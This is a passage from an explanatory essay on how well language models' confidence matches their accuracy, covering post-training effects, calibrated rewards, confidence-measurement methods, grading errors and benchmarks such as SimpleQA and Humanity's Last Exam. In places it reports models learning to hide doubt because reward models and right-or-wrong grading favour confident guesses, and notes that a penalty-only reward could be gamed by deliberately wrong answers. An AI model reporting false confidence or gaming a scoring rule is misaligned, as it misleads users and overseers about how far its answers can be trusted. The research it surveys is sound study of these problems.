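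Later studies of open models, whose probabilities anyone can inspect, mostly also find that post-training makes calibration worse. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (Moore, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 base models with their post-trained versions, using several measures of uncertainty based on token probabilities. On multiple-choice general-knowledge questions, post-training made calibration significantly worse by many of these measures. But when the models answered the same questions in their own words, some measures improved.

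The effect depends on the kind of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to predict example answers, with the same log loss as before. Preference training, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. Reinforcement learning rewards answers that score well. Nakkiran and colleagues tested three versions of a model made by Mistral. The base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were fairly well calibrated, but the version that had also gone through DPO was much worse.

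*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) followed a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 through all three kinds of training. After the last stage, confident errors made up 3.83% of answers by one of the study's criteria, 13.7 times the base model's rate. That last stage, reinforcement learning, raised the rate by 37%. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), reinforcement learning on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B raised average confidence on competition mathematics from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the model became very confident even when it was wrong.

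In a more controlled comparison, *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained copies of a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on seven tasks, using the same data for every method. The copy with supervised fine-tuning had an ECE of 0.034 and an AUROC of 0.88, and the copy with reinforcement learning had an ECE of 0.135 and an AUROC of 0.81. The original model had already gone through reinforcement learning, so supervised training seems able to undo some of the harm to calibration. It may produce less accurate models, though. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026), models with reinforcement learning were on average 3% more accurate than those with supervised fine-tuning, but most of their confidences stayed close to 100%.

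Other repairs work too, which suggests that post-training distorts the information more than it destroys it. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used a small base model to correct GPT-4o's confidences, without needing the right answers, and cut its ECE from 21% to 7%. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) used further training to reduce the calibration error of a DPO-trained model from 0.195 to 0.024. When the researchers trained for low ECE alone, the model drifted towards random guessing, an extreme version of respondent B's strategy, with an ECE near zero and an accuracy of 25%.

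Without such repairs, post-trained models tend to be overconfident. The 11 models that Michael and colleagues tested stated an average confidence of 88% but got 79% of the questions right.

### Why post-training raises confidence

One cause is the change in what training rewards. Suppose a model can give either of two answers, one with a 70% chance of being right and the other with 30%, and a right answer earns one point. If the model gives the better answer with probability p, its expected reward is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), or 0.3 + 0.4p. This is highest at p = 1, whereas log loss would keep p at 0.7. A model trained this way will give the better answer every time, so its token probabilities and the agreement among its answers will suggest certainty even though it is wrong 30% of the time.

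People's preferences may be another cause. Developers often train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, so that it predicts which answers people will prefer. The reward model then scores the assistant's answers during reinforcement learning. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) appended confidence scores to answers and found that reward models gave higher rewards to answers with higher confidence scores.

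*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people disliked hedging. They didn't favor emphatic certainty either, since emphatic phrases were a little more common in the answers they rejected than in those they chose. A reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and emphatic ones 0.82, and it scored hedged statements lowest. An assistant trained on these scores would therefore learn to leave out its doubts.

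Newer reward models have the same bias. All of those tested in *One Bias After Another* (2026) preferred a direct wrong answer to a wrong answer that admitted doubt. Adding expressions of doubt to the correct answers reduced the reward models' accuracy at picking the better answer by an average of 22.6%.

The conversational format may also affect confidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites experiments in which post-trained models were significantly more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it came from the user.

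Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess that might be right scores higher on average than "I don't know". If a model can correctly answer 60 of 100 questions and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the others, it will score about 68 by guessing and 60 by answering "I don't know" to the rest. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

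They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is q, the expected score for answering is

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when q is above t. At a threshold of 75%, a mistake costs three points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right is then worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, and one with a 60% chance is worth −0.6, so the model does better to decline.

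This argument explains models' guessing more fully than their overconfidence. Ordinary grading ignores confidence, so a model could say it was only 20% sure of a guess and still get the point if the guess was right. Such grading gives the model no reason to report its doubts, which dislike of hedging encourages it to hide. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, also blame right-or-wrong scoring, but they warn that models taught to say "I don't know" may withhold things they do know.

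Kalai and colleagues note that post-training reduces some errors that base models copy from their training text, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The calibration plots don't show this benefit. Post-training can therefore make a model's answers more accurate while making its confidence less reliable.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

If the wrong reward causes overconfidence, a better one might prevent it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence with each answer and subtracted a Brier penalty from the usual point for being right. With p for the stated confidence and y for the outcome, as in the Brier score,

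reward = y − (p − y)²

If an answer has a chance q of being right and the model states confidence p, the expected reward is q² − (p − q)². The model maximizes this by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating p = q. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.49 if the model states 70% confidence and 0.40 if it claims certainty. For an answer with a 40% chance, the expected reward is at most 0.16.

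Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could give a deliberately wrong answer, state 0% confidence and get a perfect score. Log loss would not work as the penalty, because an answer with a 50% chance of being right would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the zero for a deliberately wrong answer.

Damani and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter base model on questions that came with several paragraphs of text, and often removed a paragraph that the model needed. They then tested it on those questions and on six other sets covering trivia, science, common sense and mathematics.

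| Model | Accuracy, trained task | ECE, trained task | Accuracy, new tasks | ECE, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| With the Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On the trained task, the penalty nearly eliminated miscalibration with little loss of accuracy. On the new tasks, ordinary training made calibration worse than the base model's, while training with the penalty roughly halved the base model's ECE. The penalty also improved discrimination on the new tasks, where AUROC was 0.68 compared with 0.50 after ordinary training. But ECE on those tasks was still high, at 0.21, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers. A version trained on mathematics was also less well calibrated on other subjects, with an ECE of 0.25 compared with 0.10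 on mathematics. These models reasoned before they answered, so the results don't directly concern intuition.

The base model's poor scores are compatible with Nakkiran and colleagues' findings, because Damani and colleagues asked the model to write down a number, whereas Nakkiran and colleagues measured how often a model's answers agreed with one another. Training a model to predict text pushes it to match its answers to the text, but not to make a written "90%" match its own accuracy. After post-training, the written number can be the better guide. Damani and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Katherine Tian and others, which found that models trained on human preferences were better calibrated in their stated confidence than in their token probabilities.

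Later work has varied the reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the confidence a model expresses in its reasoning as well as its confidence in the final answer. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) sets out the conditions under which a reward encourages both accuracy and calibration, and shows that some other rewards push models towards overconfidence or underconfidence.

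Even a well-designed reward can produce a model that resembles respondent B. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* tested three methods that use such rewards, including the one by Damani and colleagues. All three improved ECE and the Brier score during training but worsened AUROC. The models sampled only a few different confidence values per question, so training had little chance to reinforce a value that would have scored better. A preliminary round of supervised training doubled the number of values sampled and improved all three scores.

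*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) describes a method that reads confidence directly from inside the model instead of having the model write a number. The training program can then calculate how each parameter should change to make that confidence more accurate, whereas a written number affects training only through the reward it earns. In tests on mathematics and programming, this method achieved better accuracy and calibration than the alternatives.

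## How is calibration measured when the answer is free text?

On multiple-choice questions, researchers can use the probability a model gives to an answer's letter as its confidence. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that this confidence was well calibrated for large base models built by Anthropic, as long as the models saw the lettered options first. Without the options, the different wordings of each answer would split its probability. Calibration became much worse when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", because the models then had to judge whether any listed answer was right as well as which was most plausible.

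Free text poses both difficulties. Suppose a researcher asks a model which city hosted the 1904 Summer Olympics and samples ten answers. The right answer is St. Louis.

| Answer as written | Times |
|---|---|
| St. Louis | 3 |
| Saint Louis | 2 |
| St. Louis, Missouri | 1 |
| It was St. Louis | 1 |
| Chicago | 2 |
| London | 1 |

Even if these counts match the model's probabilities exactly, its confidence in St. Louis could come out at 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, depending on the method.

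### The probability of the written answer

The oldest method computes confidence by multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each given the tokens before it. Suppose the tokens are "St.", "Louis" and a marker that ends the answer. Four of the ten answers start with "St.", all four continue with "Louis", and three of those four then stop. The confidence in "St. Louis" is therefore 0.40 × 1.00 × 0.75 = 0.30, although the model names the city 70% of the time. If the sampled answer is "It was St. Louis", the confidence is only 0.10. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) gives this splitting of probability across wordings as a reason to expect such confidences to be too low.

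A longer answer also tends to get a lower probability, even if the extra words add no doubt, because every factor is at most 1. A common remedy is to take the nth root of the product, where n is the number of tokens. That gives 0.67 for "St. Louis" and 0.63 for "St. Louis, Missouri", which are sensibly close. But the result is no longer a probability. The model answers "Chicago" only 20% of the time, but the end marker is certain and raises the average to 0.45.

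Another option is to list candidate answers, take the model's probability for one wording of each, and rescale those probabilities to add up to 100%. If St. Louis, Chicago and London have probabilities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, St. Louis gets 50%. This turns the task back into multiple choice, and someone has to supply the list.

### Asking whether an answer is true

Kadavath and colleagues avoided the wording problem by asking the model a second question. They showed it the original question and a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false, and recorded the probability it gave to A, which they called P(True). A model can give the same P(True) to different wordings of an answer, such as "Saint Louis" and "It was St. Louis", and the method also works for answers the model rarely produces.

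"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" tested P(True), the probability a model gives that its own proposed answer is true, on trivia, arithmetic, school mathematics, programming and predicting the last word of a passage. Without any examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With twenty examples it was reasonably well calibrated, although the examples helped less with telling right answers from wrong ones. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right far more often when P(True) was above 50% than it was overall.

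Models of every size were better at judging smaller models' answers than their own, presumably because a model's own mistakes look plausible to it. Showing a model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them improved its judgment. If the answers disagree, such as "St. Louis", "Chicago" and "London", the model has some evidence that it is unsure. The gain was smaller for long answers, such as computer programs.

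The same team also trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and labelled each one right or wrong. With the ten Olympic answers, the training data would contain seven copies of the question labelled "I know" and three labelled "I don't know", so the model should learn to output 70%. This estimate depends only on the question, not on which answer the model then gives.

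The 52-billion-parameter model's P(IK) was very well calibrated on new trivia questions. The table shows how well P(IK) transferred from trivia to other tasks, and how much it helped to train on trivia, arithmetic, missing-word and programming tasks together. Neither training set included school mathematics.

| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier, trained on trivia | Brier, trained on four tasks |
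|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Missing words | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Programming | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| School mathematics | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

Discrimination transferred better than calibration. On missing words, the model trained on trivia gave low probabilities to nearly everything, and its Brier score of 0.43 was much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always assigning 50%. P(IK) did rise when the prompt included a relevant document or a useful hint.

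P(IK) might only measure how hard a question is for anyone. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each predicted its own successes slightly better than the other's.

### Asking for a number

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* prompts the model for its best guess and a percentage confidence that the guess is correct. This method doesn't require access to token probabilities, so it works with any chatbot. Researchers can also ask the model to express its uncertainty in words, as *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) does by telling it to hedge its answer precisely, but then someone has to decide what probability a phrase like "probably St. Louis" represents.

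Stated confidence became popular after Katherine Tian and others reported favourable results in 2023, but a year later Miao Xiong and others found that it was generally too high. It can be far too high on obscure facts. In *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026), it had an ECE of 0.618 on PopQA, a set of trivia questions often about little-known people, places and works. A correction fitted on other questions reduced the ECE to 0.029.

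A model's stated confidences also need not be consistent with one another. Asked about each city separately, the model might be 90% confident in St. Louis, 60% in Chicago and 40% in London, although only one can be right. Dividing by the total of 190% would lower St. Louis to 47%. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) describes a more refined method, in which the model also invents rival answers and states its confidence in them. The method then combines the adjusted confidence with the agreement among sampled answers. In two of the paper's tests, this lowered ECE by 0.099 and 0.092 on average compared with the next best method.

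### Sampling and grouping by meaning

Nakkiran and colleagues tested base models by treating the share of sampled answers that agree as the model's confidence. Seven of the ten answers name St. Louis, so this method gives that answer a confidence of 70%.

*Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced a related measure, semantic entropy. It has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. A language model makes this judgement.
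3. Add up the probabilities within each group and compute the entropy of the groups, −Σ p log p, which is zero when all the answers mean the same thing and grows as they scatter.

The Olympic answers form groups with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the semantic entropy is 0.80, using natural logarithms. Treating the six wordings as six different answers would give 1.70. The difference matters most when a model consistently gives the right answer but varies its phrasing. If it says St. Louis in ten equally likely ways, the entropy over wordings is 2.30, while the semantic entropy is zero.

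*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) used the method to detect confabulations, its term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* summarises the result as a consistent advantage over token-level confidence in detecting errors. The method would miss a wrong answer that the model gives consistently. If the model had learned that Chicago hosted the Games and said so ten times, the entropy would be zero and the agreement 100%. Entropy can be scored by AUROC, but because it is not a probability, it needs a conversion before anyone can draw a calibration curve.

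Agreement is also a noisy measure when there are only ten samples. A model that produces "St. Louis" 70% of the time will often produce it five or nine times out of ten, and this noise flattens the calibration curve just as noise in people's reports does. Agreement also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the software's choices are. At a temperature of zero, all ten answers would normally be the same.

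Some questions also have many right answers. One example, which Kadavath and colleagues credit to Owain Evans, is to name a composite (non-prime) whole number from 1 to 100. A model that picked numbers at random would be right about three-quarters of the time, but its answers would rarely match each other. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) is about calibration on such questions.

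### Ranges for numerical answers

St. Louis hosted the Olympics in 1904, so 1905 is a better answer than 1950, but right-or-wrong scoring marks both as wrong. Using a range of years avoids this problem. Either the model gives a low and a high year that it is 80% sure the true year falls between, as in DanRKAlex's bird benchmark, or the researcher samples many years from the model and takes the middle 80%.

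The usual check is how often the ranges contain the truth, but respondent B's trick works here too. A judge can reach exactly 80% by giving four ranges from zero to a billion and a fifth that is certainly wrong. A better score for an 80% range is

score = width + 10 × (distance by which the truth falls outside)

and lower is better. The range 1900–1908 scores 8, and 1908–1912 scores 4 + 10 × 4 = 44. Raising the upper limit by one year costs one point and saves ten whenever the truth lies beyond it, so it pays until the chance of that falls to 10%. The same holds for the lower limit, which leaves 80% in between.

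### Predictors trained on internal states

A model's internal state as it processes text consists of long lists of numbers. Researchers can record these numbers for many questions, note which answers were right, and train a small program to predict correctness from them. P(IK) is similar, except that Kadavath and colleagues trained the whole model along with the added predictor.

*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) compared these approaches on PopQA. The table gives averages for ordinary assistants. SAPLMA is a predictor trained on internal states, and the hidden score is also computed from them.

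| Source of confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the written answer | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| P(True) | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| Stated confidence | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| P(IK) | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| SAPLMA | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.88 |
| Hidden score | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.57 |

Stated confidence had the worst ECE and Brier score, and it did even worse in reasoning models, where its ECE was 0.71. The hidden score had the best ECE but, like respondent B, almost no ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. SAPLMA's high AUROC suggests that the models' internal states contain much information about their errors that their stated confidence leaves out.

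The ranking may not hold for other tasks. When models graded students' work in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026), self-reported confidence was the best calibrated of the methods tested.

### Who decides what is right?

A calibration curve also requires marking every answer right or wrong. The easiest way is to have a program compare each answer with a reference. A person would accept all seven of the model's right answers, but if the reference is "St. Louis", a program that requires an exact match accepts only three. One that accepts any answer containing the reference accepts five, but still misses "Saint Louis".

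The effect on the curve is easy to calculate if grading errors are unrelated to confidence. Let a be the true accuracy at some level of confidence, m the share of right answers that the grader rejects, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

measured accuracy = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f

In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) had people check 141 answers from two models. Exact match had rejected 48 of the 115 right answers (42%) and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. On another set of answers, the paper tested BEM, a model trained to recognise equivalent answers. BEM was too lenient, rejecting about 15% of right answers (m) and accepting about 40% of wrong ones (f). The table shows how a perfectly calibrated model would look with each grader.

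| Confidence and true accuracy | Measured by exact match | Measured by BEM |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 52% | 80% |
| 60% | 35% | 67% |
| 30% | 17% | 53% |

With exact-match grading, the model looks overconfident at every confidence level, and by 38 points at the highest. With the lenient grader, it looks overconfident at high confidence levels and underconfident at low ones, much as people do on quizzes.

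Such errors can lead researchers to make a model's confidence less accurate. Feng and colleagues fitted corrections to stated confidences, using exact match to decide which answers were right, and kept whichever version had the best Brier score. The chosen versions were 0.239 points better than the raw confidences by exact match, but 0.103 points worse by the human verdicts. For example, the model gave one right answer a confidence of 1.00, and the correction lowered this to 0.72. That raised the squared error from 0 to 0.08, but because exact match had marked the answer wrong, the error appeared to fall from 1 to 0.52.

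If a system accepted only answers with at least 80% confidence, using the chosen versions would lose 57.4 right answers per 100 and block only 7.8 more wrong ones. When the team repeated the test on new questions, the difference was in the same direction but only 0.017, which could be chance.

Grading errors that depend on an answer's length can make some uncertainty measures look better than they are. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) tested eight measures of uncertainty with seven graders. Random grading errors pull every measure's AUROC towards 0.5 but favour none. Some popular graders that count shared words are biased towards short answers. The probability of the written answer has the same bias, so these graders overrate it as a measure. Counting the characters in an answer was competitive with the proper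 measures under those graders, but came last when a language model did the grading.

Language models agreed most closely with human graders in that study. They now do much of the grading, but they still make mistakes, especially when the reference answers are incomplete. Feng and colleagues collected 26 answers that were marked wrong in a dataset but that people judged right. Model graders that saw only the references gave these answers average scores of about 0.3 out of 1, and graders that also saw retrieved facts gave 0.65 to 0.78. Santilli and colleagues warn against using the same model to grade answers and to measure confidence, because its errors on the two tasks are likely to coincide.

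If people grade a sample of the answers, researchers can estimate m and f and solve the equation above for a. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) develops a correction for biased model graders, with confidence intervals.

### Long answers

A biography of an athlete might contain twenty claims, eighteen of them true. Grading the whole text as right or wrong is then nearly useless, because if each claim independently had a 90% chance of being right, all twenty would be right only 12% of the time. Sampling several biographies and counting how many have the same meaning also fails, because no two mean exactly the same thing.

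Researchers usually split the text into claims, then grade each claim for correctness and assign it a confidence. To base that confidence on agreement between answers, they can turn a claim such as "she won gold in 1904" into the question "When did she win gold?" and sample several answers to it.

Claims in the same text are not independent. A model that has confused two athletes will get many details wrong together, so a thousand claims from fifty biographies are weaker evidence than a thousand separate questions. A model's answers also determine which claims get tested. A model that makes only safe claims faces an easier test than one that includes riskier details, and the hard-easy effect can then make the two look differently calibrated.

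### SimpleQA and Humanity's Last Exam

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that models answer in short free text. Each question was written to have a single indisputable answer, and each response is graded as correct, incorrect or not attempted. OpenAI measured calibration by asking models to state their confidence, and by asking each question 100 times to see how often the same answer recurred. Stated confidence rose with accuracy but was too high in every model, and larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones. When questions were repeated, the reasoning model o1-preview was the best calibrated, with answer frequencies close to its accuracy. However, OpenAI counted answers as the same only if the strings were identical, so varied phrasing would have lowered the frequencies.

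Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 much harder questions from specialists, and most require a free-text answer. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, each model gives an answer and a confidence, and OpenAI's o3-mini compares the answer with the key. The calibration error is like ECE, except that it squares the gaps before averaging and then takes the square root, which gives large gaps more weight. Respondent A, whose ECE is 5 points, would have a calibration error of 7 points. When HLE launched in 2025, models typically had calibration errors above 80 points and accuracies below 10%.

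Calibration errors have since fallen, partly because accuracy has risen. The last column shows roughly what the calibration error would be for a model with the same accuracy that always claimed 95% confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 95% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 49 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 51 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 59 |
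| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 71 |

Gemini's score is no better than that of a model that always gives 95% confidence, and Kimi's is only slightly better. The most accurate model on Scale's list gets 54.8% right with an error of 39. The second gets 46.5% right with an error of 20, the lowest on the list, so high errors are not inevitable on questions this hard. Accuracy is still rising quickly. On HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions released in September 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 gets 80.2% right. At that accuracy, a model that always gave 100% confidence would have an error of only about 20.

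HLE's choice of questions also exaggerates overconfidence. Contributors could submit a free-text question only if several leading models got it wrong. Even a perfectly calibrated model is wrong on a tenth of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, and a test made up of only those questions would show 90% confidence and no right answers. Newer models weren't used to select the questions, but they probably make some of the same mistakes as the older ones.

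The same filter lets through questions whose official answer is wrong, since a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, from the company FutureHouse, reports that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions. The exam's creators did their own check and estimated the error rate at 18%.

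For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts check the whole exam. The experts approved 668 questions, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. On questions whose wording or answer they had changed, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52% and its calibration error fell from 63 to 28. On the full set of text-only questions, the error fell from 45 to 36. Much of the apparent overconfidence on the faulty questions therefore came from grading errors. The repairs may make the models look slightly better than they are, because the team used model answers as supporting evidence, but the experts made the final decisions.

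Many of the models on these lists reason before they answer, so their scores are not evidence about intuition in the sense used here.

### Which methods also work with people?

The methods answer different questions, and only some of them have a human counterpart.

| Method | What it estimates | Human counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the written answer | How likely the model is to use these exact words | None |
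| P(True) | Whether a proposed answer looks right | Judging a proposed answer |
| P(IK) | Whether the respondent can answer the question | Predicting success before answering |
| Stated confidence | How sure the respondent claims to be | The same question |
| Agreement or semantic entropy | How consistently the same answer comes back | Repeated questioning, though people remember what they said |
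| Ranges | How far off a number might be | The same question |
| Predictor trained on internal states | What the model's internal state reveals about its errors | None in an ordinary quiz |

Stated confidence and ranges allow the most direct comparison, because people and models can answer identical questions. On PopQA, though, stated confidence was the least accurate way to estimate how likely a model was to be right. A model whose stated confidence is worse calibrated than people's may therefore have information about its own accuracy that it fails to report. Using a trained predictor for the model would favor the model, unless people's confidence was also corrected based on their past answers.

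## What did the miscalibration of early models reveal about their errors?

A model can be confidently wrong for several reasons. It may have a usable signal of doubt but report it on the wrong scale, as respondent A did. It may have no such signal. Or it may have learned a falsehood and be confident because its training texts presented it as certain. Studies of models from 2019 to 2022 contain likely examples of all three. Those models are obsolete, but their failures are unusually easy to see.

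### Doubt on the wrong scale

Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2021), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, tested three early models: Google's T5, Facebook's BART and OpenAI's GPT-2. They took the probabilities each model gave to the candidate answers and rescaled them to add up to 100%. The resulting confidences were badly calibrated.

Most of the tests used UnifiedQA, a version of T5 with extra training on question-answering data. The three-billion-parameter version got 77% of a mixture of multiple-choice questions right, with an ECE of 0.095. On harder exam questions, it got 44% right, with an ECE of 0.222. Most of its confidences were close to 0% or 100%. For example, when asked which process produces oxygen and sugar, it gave "respiration" nearly 100% and "photosynthesis" nearly 0%.

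The simplest repair is temperature scaling, which raises each candidate's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 100%. At T = 2, a model that had given four options 90%, 5%, 3% and 2% would give the top option 64%. The top option never changes, so accuracy stays the same. On the exam questions, temperature scaling cut the ECE of one version of UnifiedQA from 0.144 to 0.075.

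Jiang and colleagues combined this with three other fixes. They trained the models further to separate right answers from wrong ones, added a Wikipedia passage to the question, and summed the probabilities of several phrasings of each answer. Phrasing mattered a great deal, and in one example the model gave the right answer a probability of 4% when the answer was worded "devoted" and 94% when it was worded "dedicated". The table shows the combined effect on the mixed questions. All the models started from the same question-answering training.

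| Model | Accuracy before | ECE before | Accuracy after | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (0.7 billion parameters) | 41% | 0.243 | 43% | 0.069 |
| BART (0.4 billion) | 66% | 0.166 | 59% | 0.065 |
| UnifiedQA (3 billion) | 77% | 0.095 | 75% | 0.044 |
| UnifiedQA (11 billion) | 82% | 0.067 | 81% | 0.032 |

Much of the miscalibration was therefore easy to remove, as one would expect if the models' confidence was on the wrong scale. But the right scale depends on the questions. The best temperature was 1.35 for the datasets used to fit the correction and 1.13 for the test datasets, so the correction overshot there and turned UnifiedQA from overconfident to underconfident.

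A lower ECE is also weaker evidence here than it seems, because Jiang and colleagues counted every candidate answer, not only the one the model chose. A model that gave 25% to each of the four options on every question would have scored a perfect zero. They guarded against this by choosing the temperature with log loss, a proper scoring rule. They did not report AUROC, which would have measured how well the models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

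The exam questions came from a test of 57 subjects that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). They gave the test to GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, and used the probabilities it assigned to the letters A to D as its confidence. GPT-3 got about 38% right when the prompt contained only the question, and 44% when it also contained five solved examples. For each subject, the researchers compared GPT-3's average confidence with its accuracy.

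Without examples in the prompt, the gap between GPT-3's confidence and its accuracy reached 24 percentage points in some subjects, and the correlation between the two across subjects was 0.63. With examples, the largest gap was 14 points and the correlation was 0.81. The smallest subjects had 100 questions, where luck typically moves accuracy by about 5 points, so chance could explain a good part of the 14-point gap but could hardly explain the 24-point one. The examples changed none of GPT-3's parameters, which suggests that it already had some of the information it needed to be better calibrated. However, averages by subject show only that GPT-3 had some sense of which subjects were hard, not whether it could tell its right answers from its wrong ones within a subject such as chemistry or law.

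Early models were poorly calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but in 2022 Kadavath and colleagues found that large base models were well calibrated on them. A year later, OpenAI's plots showed the same for the GPT-4 base model.

### Teaching GPT-3 to report its doubt

If a model has a signal of doubt, training might teach it to express that signal in words. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, tried this with GPT-3 on arithmetic. They chose arithmetic because GPT-3's abilities there differed so much from people's that it could not succeed by copying how people express doubt.

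Their training questions covered addition, subtraction and related tasks, divided into narrow types by number of digits and format. They sampled 100 questions of each type, recorded GPT-3's answers, and labelled every answer with GPT-3's success rate on that type. If GPT-3 got 19% of a type right, every answer of that type was labelled "19%", whether or not it was correct. They then trained GPT-3 to predict the label from the question and its own answer. They kept the answers fixed, so any improvement had to come from its confidence estimates.

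The trained model was tested on two new sets of questions. One contained multiplication, division and related tasks, and the other had questions with many right answers, such as "Name any prime number below 208". GPT-3 did much better on the second set, with a median accuracy of 65% across question types, compared with 21% on the training questions. A well-calibrated model would therefore have to state much higher confidence on that set than it had usually seen in training.

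The table compares the trained model's stated confidence with three alternatives. P(True) here comes from a copy of GPT-3 trained to judge whether its answers were true. The constant is the single number that best fit the training questions. ECE here uses bins that each hold the same number of predictions.

| Source of confidence | Brier, many answers | ECE, many answers | Brier, multiplication and division | ECE, multiplication and division |
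|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
| Probability of the written answer | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.104 | 0.094 |
| P(True) after training | 0.337 | 0.384 | 0.117 | 0.071 |
| Constant | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |

On questions with many correct answers, GPT-3's stated confidence was clearly the best measure, though still too low. The probability of the written answer was a poor measure because GPT-3 could assign full confidence to 37 being correct and still be just as likely to write 41 or 43.

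The training worked less well for multiplication and division, where the stated number was no better than the constant and the probability of the written answer was much better than either. So GPT-3 had useful information about these answers that its stated confidence left out. A version that chose among five confidence labels instead of writing a number did somewhat better, with a Brier score of 0.127. The labels were first names such as "john" and "sam", which worked slightly better than "low" and "high". The training method may be partly responsible for the poor results. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that it could lead GPT-3 to give "10 × 10 = 100" a low confidence merely because the model gets most two-digit multiplications wrong.

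Training could have created GPT-3's sense of doubt or only given the model a way to express it. GPT-3 did almost as well without that training if the prompt contained 50 examples of answers with confidences. Because 50 examples can illustrate only a small fraction of the question types, this suggests that GPT-3 already represented something related to its chance of being right.

For a more direct test, Lin and colleagues trained a simple predictor of correctness on embeddings, a model's internal representations of a text. On multiplication and division, its Brier score was 0.140 (lower is better), compared with 0.177 for a second predictor that used only visible features of the question, such as the operation and the number of digits. On questions with many answers, the second predictor did slightly better, scoring 0.297 to the first's 0.312. The embeddings came from a version of GPT-3 with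 different training, so the test shows that information about correctness was available in a related model, but it doesn't show that GPT-3 used that information when it stated a confidence. Lin and colleagues call the evidence tentative.

Later assistants can state a percentage without this special training, though their percentages were still too high on SimpleQA.

### Replies without a signal

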